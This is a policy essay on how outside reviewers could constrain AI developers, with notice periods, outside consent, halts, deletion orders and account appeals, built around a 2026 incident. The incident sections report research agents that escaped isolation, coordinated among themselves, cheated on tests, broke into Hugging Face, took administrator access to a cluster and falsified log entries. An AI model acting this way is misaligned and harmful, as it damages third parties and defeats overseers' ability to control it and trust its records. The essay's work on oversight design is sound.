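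Caputo's proposals suggest a way round part of this disagreement. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The bank also doesn't depend on Congress for its money. Caputo would give a developer's safety teams similar protection from dismissal and a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth. Because this would protect the teams rather than the rules, a team could still recommend dropping a bad rule, and it could recommend keeping an expensive one without fear of dismissal. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and Meta can let its Oversight Board's money run out. Protecting overseers wouldn't constrain rival developers that hadn't accepted the same rules, though, and incompetent overseers would be hard to replace.

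### Notice, outside consent and conditional promises

A notice period gives others time to respond while the old rule still applies. If Anthropic had needed to give 90 days' notice, the pause commitment would have lasted until late May, and employees, customers and legislators could have argued about it before it ended. The notice requirement could apply only to changes that loosen the rules, so that stricter rules take effect at once. Ninety days is long enough for a rival to release a new model, so a developer might insist on something closer to OpenAI's 21 days. Three weeks is probably enough time for an attorney general to file a lawsuit, but not for a legislature to pass a law.

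Amendments could also require the consent of someone outside management. Suppose a developer proposes 100 changes to its safety rules over several years, of which 70 correct mistakes and 30 avoid an inconvenient duty. All 100 take effect if managers decide alone, while the 70 mistakes stay in place if the rules are permanent. An outside body that judged each change correctly four times out of five would allow 56 of the corrections and 6 of the evasions. Compared with leaving the decision to managers, it would stop 24 evasions but block 14 corrections. This would be an improvement unless blocking a correction does, on average, more than 1.7 times as much harm as allowing an evasion.

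Anthropic could give its trust a veto over weaker safeguards by changing "in consultation with" the trust to "with the consent of" the trust. This would be a modest extension of the trust's existing veto over reviewers, although the founders and employees might still be able to overrule the trustees.

A promise can also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's current policy contains two such promises about models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will match their safety or wait until it can. (A third promise, to try to adopt a competitor's better safeguards when they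 cost no more, doesn't necessarily require any delay.)

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That seems the most likely situation, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for abandoning the old pause. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and the first duty to delay ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The auditors that six companies are due to hire by 31 December could help make that decision independent. If every auditor reported to a common body on whether its client met the same standard, that body could announce when the conditions applied. A developer would then know that its rivals were under the same duty, and couldn't end its own duty by changing its mind about them.

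### The events that would test each constraint

OpenAI's safety committee would face a serious test if it halted a model that had passed the company's own risk checks while a competitor was about to release something similar. The test would be whether the halt lasted until the committee was satisfied, and whether its members still had their seats a year later. The public might not hear of such a halt, since Kolter, the committee's chair, testified about earlier delays only because Elon Musk sued. The committee could keep the public informed by publishing the date and length of each delay some months afterwards, without describing the model.

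OpenAI's agreement with California would be tested if the nonprofit gave notice that it meant to surrender its special shares or reduce the committee's authority. If the attorney general objected and OpenAI went ahead, a San Francisco judge would have to decide whether the company had promised to keep the arrangement or only to warn the state before changing it. OpenAI might instead drop the plan after a private objection. The agreement would then have worked, but outsiders could easily miss that.

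Anthropic's trust would face a test of its independence if it removed a director who had supported a release that the founders wanted but the trustees considered unsafe. If the founders and employees overruled the trust, that would show its power had always depended on their consent. If they accepted the decision despite disliking it, that would be much better evidence of independence than any number of appointments that everyone welcomed.

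Anthropic's conditional promise to delay would apply if it built a model that could double the pace of AI progress while its competitors were clearly behind. A delay of several months would be expensive and easy to see. If Anthropic announced after two weeks that its lead was no longer significant, outsiders would need an independent assessment of its rivals to know whether it had kept the promise.

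## What a reviewer could order an AI developer to do

Even a reviewer whose rulings are binding needs effective remedies to order. If a company wrongly closes somebody's account, the reviewer can order it reopened, and mistakes are easy to correct. Remedies are harder when a model may be dangerous, because the reviewer might have to stop work within hours, on incomplete evidence, and then check whether engineers have locked away every copy. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates what such orders would involve and how little time a reviewer would have had to issue them.

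### Closed accounts

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals in that period and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number appealed. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Many of those accounts presumably belonged to spammers who never expected to get them back. But if users appealed and won at the same rates as before, Anthropic would have reversed over 13,000 of those bans as mistakes.

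Someone who loses a Claude account can log in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. They can also still export their data. OpenAI takes appeals through a link in its notice or an online form. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user with years of work in an account described getting an automated rejection. The reply suggested appealing again and gave no timeline. Google also uses a form, at least for its coding tool Antigravity. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user complained that Google had promised to restore the account within 72 hours but hadn't done so after 90. Two complaints aren't enough to judge how well either company usually handles appeals. But all three companies send appeals to their own staff or systems, and suing over a $20 subscription makes little sense.

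When an AI developer bans a user, an outside reviewer could order it to restore the account, explain the ban or pay compensation. Support staff can restore an account in minutes, and the user can check by logging in. An explanation should name the rule and the conduct that broke it, but not how the developer detected it, since that would help abusers avoid detection. Compensation matters most to businesses. If a clinic used a developer's model to answer patients' booking questions and was wrongly banned for four days, getting the account back wouldn't recover the lost bookings.

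The number of appeals is a bigger problem than the remedies. At half an hour each, 52,000 appeals would keep about 30 people busy for six months. A reviewer could instead take a random sample of 400 rejected appeals. If it found that 40 of those users should have won, it could be fairly confident that between 7% and 13% of all the rejections were wrong. It could then order the company to reconsider the whole category. Meta's Oversight Board, which picks a few dozen important cases a year, can't estimate how many other users have the same complaint.

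### Orders in a safety case

The orders a reviewer might give about a dangerous model differ in who has to act and how easily an outsider can check compliance.

| Order | Who carries it out | How an outsider could check | How fast it must work | Whether the harm can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Managers and the engineers who run the service | Try to use the model; inspect the list of customers with early access | Before the release | Partly, if the developer can switch the model off; not if it has published the model |
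| Restrict internal use | Research and security staff | Access logs, computing records, surprise inspections | Minutes to hours | Staff can repair computers but can't take back stolen data |
| Fix a safeguard | Security engineers | Have independent testers try to defeat it | Days or weeks, with the system off meanwhile | Not for harm done before the repair |
| Notify victims | Legal and security staff | Compare the notices with the logs; ask the victims | About a day after identifying them | Late notice can't restore the chance to limit the damage |
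| Delete a model | Staff who manage storage | An inventory of copies, a search and a sworn statement | Lock it within hours; delete it after the case | Deletion itself is permanent |
| Pay compensation | Finance staff or an insurer | Bank records; ask the victims | Weeks for a small firm, months for a large one | Money replaces lost income but not lost privacy |

Several of these checks depend on logs, which an AI agent may be able to alter. An inspector would want the developer to immediately copy each new log entry to a system that its models can't access.

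Delaying a release is most urgent when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access can obey a recall order by switching off the service. Once it has published them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer can do little more than take down its own download page. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them for public download about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people went on sharing and modifying copies.

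If a reviewer needs three months to decide whether publishing a model's weights would be dangerous, it needs an interim measure on the first day. That measure could be narrow, forbidding the developer to publish the weights but letting it sell access to the model if the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access at once.

### Deleting a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019. That year it told Cambridge Analytica, an already bankrupt political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo app to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the resulting models and confirm this in a sworn statement. WW, formerly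 Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over children's data, and so did the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, after its facial recognition had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

A company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count separately. These companies report their compliance to the FTC, but the public record seems to contain no independent check that they deleted the models and no penalty for keeping one. Everalbum said it had already switched to a facial recognition model trained without the app's photos, so it probably lost little by obeying its order. A developer told to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would have far more reason to keep a copy.

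A developer might also miss a copy by accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and secured the weights, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 29 July OpenAI shut down another saved version that it had since found. It had missed this copy even though it had strong reasons to find them all and outside security experts were helping. An engineer who had sworn on 23 July that the work was finished would have been sincere but mistaken.

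A deletion order would also need to cover models derived from the original. OpenAI stopped training and running those derived models on 25 July. A model can also influence later models that learn from text it produced, and finding them all would be much harder.

Deleting a model too early destroys evidence. The outside investigators of the break-in could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers. A reviewer should usually order the developer to seal a copy that the developer can open only with a second key held by an outsider, and should decide whether to order deletion only after the case and any appeals are over.

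### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings for weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says an internal team noticed in late May that an agent in a supposedly isolated environment was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, made repairs and let cybersecurity tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't realise that the agents' messages to one another were significant.

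By 8 July, agents were again communicating and reaching the internet. They were working on difficult hacking exercises, some of which were impossible, and looked for ways to cheat. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

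Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. In late July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

The outside investigation was fast and produced a detailed public report, but OpenAI set its limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information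 from the report, and its plans to fix the problems were outside the investigation's scope.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI cooperated a good deal and twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its staff had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. This is unusually direct evidence that a reviewer that relies on a company's invitation feels pressure to be tactful.

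OpenAI responded with several expensive measures that nobody had ordered. It paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also extended automated monitoring to more of its internal work. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should now pause the flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

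Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report and gave Hugging Face access to a programme for security researchers, but did not announce a $100 million contribution in its August account.

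On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit in San Francisco. He alleges that they misled the public about safety and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

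Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The office says OpenAI replied with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated. The company also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

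Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, about the value of the free access METR used. The total could be much larger if the judge counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. An order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more, but the judge would have to decide, four months or more after the break-in, what the order should require.

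### The same warning under three reviewers

A reviewer could have prevented the break-in only by acting on the earlier warnings. This comparison uses the actual dates on which OpenAI saw warnings, resumed its tests and lost control of its agents, but everything the reviewers do in it is hypothetical.

Suppose OpenAI had been required to tell an outside reviewer about the activity in May and the outage in July. By the evening of 6 July, the reviewer finds that agents have repeatedly escaped their isolation and that nobody has shown that the repairs will hold. The reviewer wants the cybersecurity tests to stay off until an independent tester has tried and failed to escape the rebuilt system.

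| | Advisory reviewer | Board created by a company charter | Regulator with power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July (hypothetical) | Recommends keeping the tests off | Orders OpenAI to keep them off, if the charter covers internal tests | Orders a 72-hour halt |
| 8 July (fact: tests had resumed) | OpenAI decides whether to wait | Tests stay off if interim orders take effect at once; they can resume if OpenAI has seven days to comply | Tests stay off |
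| 9 July (hypothetical) | No further power | The board checks computing records, if it has access | The halt ends unless officials ask a court to extend it |
| 11 July (fact: agents entered Hugging Face) | Prevented only if OpenAI took the advice | Prevented if the order was immediate and OpenAI obeyed | Prevented if the extension was still in force |
| If a break-in still happened (hypothetical) | Recommends compensation | Orders compensation, if outsiders can bring claims | Imposes a fine; Hugging Face may have to sue for its own losses |

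Advice might well have been enough. The people responding to the July outage did not know what colleagues had noticed in May, and a reviewer who knew about both could have told them in one phone call. But they thought they had made the necessary repairs, and waiting would have delayed research, so nobody can know whether they would have agreed to wait.

The charter-based board needs a wider remit than most proposals would give it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A board that could act only before a release could not have intervened. The charter-based board would also need a fast way to enforce its order, because OpenAI could have finished the tests before the board got to court.

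The regulator has the strongest power but might have struggled to keep a halt in place. On 9 July officials could have shown a judge evidence of an outage, some improvised messages and unauthorised internet access. That might not have met ARI's standard of substantial evidence of severe harm. But the halt would have stayed in force while the judge considered it, perhaps past 11 July.

All three depend on OpenAI reporting a problem that had not yet hurt anyone outside the company. Without a duty to report, the regulator would have learned about the danger when the public did. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

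After the break-in, a binding order would have mattered most for when training could restart, which OpenAI decided for itself, and for whether Hugging Face was paid. It would have added little to the immediate response, because OpenAI had already stopped the tests and locked away the model.

### What if the reviewer gets it wrong?

Few people outside the developers could have understood the evidence quickly. Even METR and Redwood's specialist investigators had to examine about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events too readily. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small experiments.

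A panel of lawyers and professors would need technical assessors. English judges have long used them in cases about collisions at sea, where experienced mariners sit beside the judge and advise on seamanship. An AI panel could keep a dozen engineers on call, with a budget for computing and access to models from more than one developer. The panel can also choose orders that require less expertise. For example, it could order a system to stay off until independent testers have failed to break out of it, without having to design the repair itself.

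Wrongful halts can be very expensive. Suppose, as in the earlier insurance example, that a three-month delay to a new model costs the developer $1.5 billion in profit, or nearly $17 million a day. Suppose also that a halt would prevent a possible accident that would do $2 billion of damage. A three-day halt costs $50 million, so it's worth ordering if the chance of the accident is above 2.5%, while a three-month halt is worth ordering only if the chance is above 75%.

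A reviewer should need much less evidence for a short halt than for a long one. It could order a 72-hour halt on reasonable suspicion of danger. To renew the order for two weeks, it would have to persuade people who had no part in the first decision that the danger was probably real. Anything longer would need a full hearing. The developer could appeal on the first day and get an answer within 48 hours. Each order would expire unless the reviewer renewed it, so a model couldn't stay blocked just because an overworked panel had neglected the case.

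The time limit should pause while the developer is late with evidence, as should a regulator's deadline for reviewing a model. Orders should also be as narrow as possible. In July, for example, a reviewer could have stopped one set of tests without affecting ChatGPT.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Publishing a full account of the July attack before the software's makers had fixed the weaknesses would have helped other attackers. OpenAI also withheld details of how it trained the main model, which rivals would have wanted to know.

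A reviewer could publish its finding, its order and whether the developer complied, and put the rest in a confidential annex for the panel, the regulator and any court that heard an appeal. METR tried something similar by stating at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the text noted. But OpenAI had the final say over what to remove. A neutral person with access to both versions should make that decision, and each deletion should have an end date. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a weakness before publishing it, which seems a reasonable starting point. Victims should immediately get the parts of the annex that concern them, so Maria would learn which patient records an agent copied, which she needs to know, but not how the developer trained it.

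### Practising before the next incident

Developers and reviewers could test much of this procedure without waiting for another attack. Researchers could start with OpenAI's 80 or so incidents. They could give several panels the evidence staff had at the first warning in each case, mixed with a larger number of warnings that turned out to be harmless, and ask which tests the panels would halt. Suppose there were 40 serious warnings and 400 harmless ones, each from a different test, and a panel halted the tests behind 80% of the serious warnings and 10% of the harmless ones. It would have stopped 32 dangerous tests and 40 safe ones. Whether that was worthwhile would depend mainly on how disruptive 40 short interruptions would be, which developers could estimate. The researchers should also record how often different panels agreed about the same warning, and whether technical assessors improved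 the panels' decisions.

Testing whether a developer can carry out a deletion order needs a different exercise. An assessor could place 20 copies of an old, harmless model around the developer's storage systems, some of them slightly altered, and then order the developer to lock every copy. The assessor would count how many copies the staff had found after a day and after a week, and how many they had missed when they declared the job finished.

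For halts, the trial should measure the time from the reviewer's first warning to the moment the computers stop, how long an appeal takes, and what the interruption costs. It could also compare advice with orders. A developer could agree to 60 unannounced drills on internal tests over a year, with only a few executives knowing which warnings were real. The panel would recommend a halt in 30 drills chosen at random and order one in the other 30. If staff stopped the tests about as quickly and as often in both groups, binding power would add little for internal tests of this kind. The drills should include some tests that staff badly want to finish, because staff would be most tempted to leave those running.
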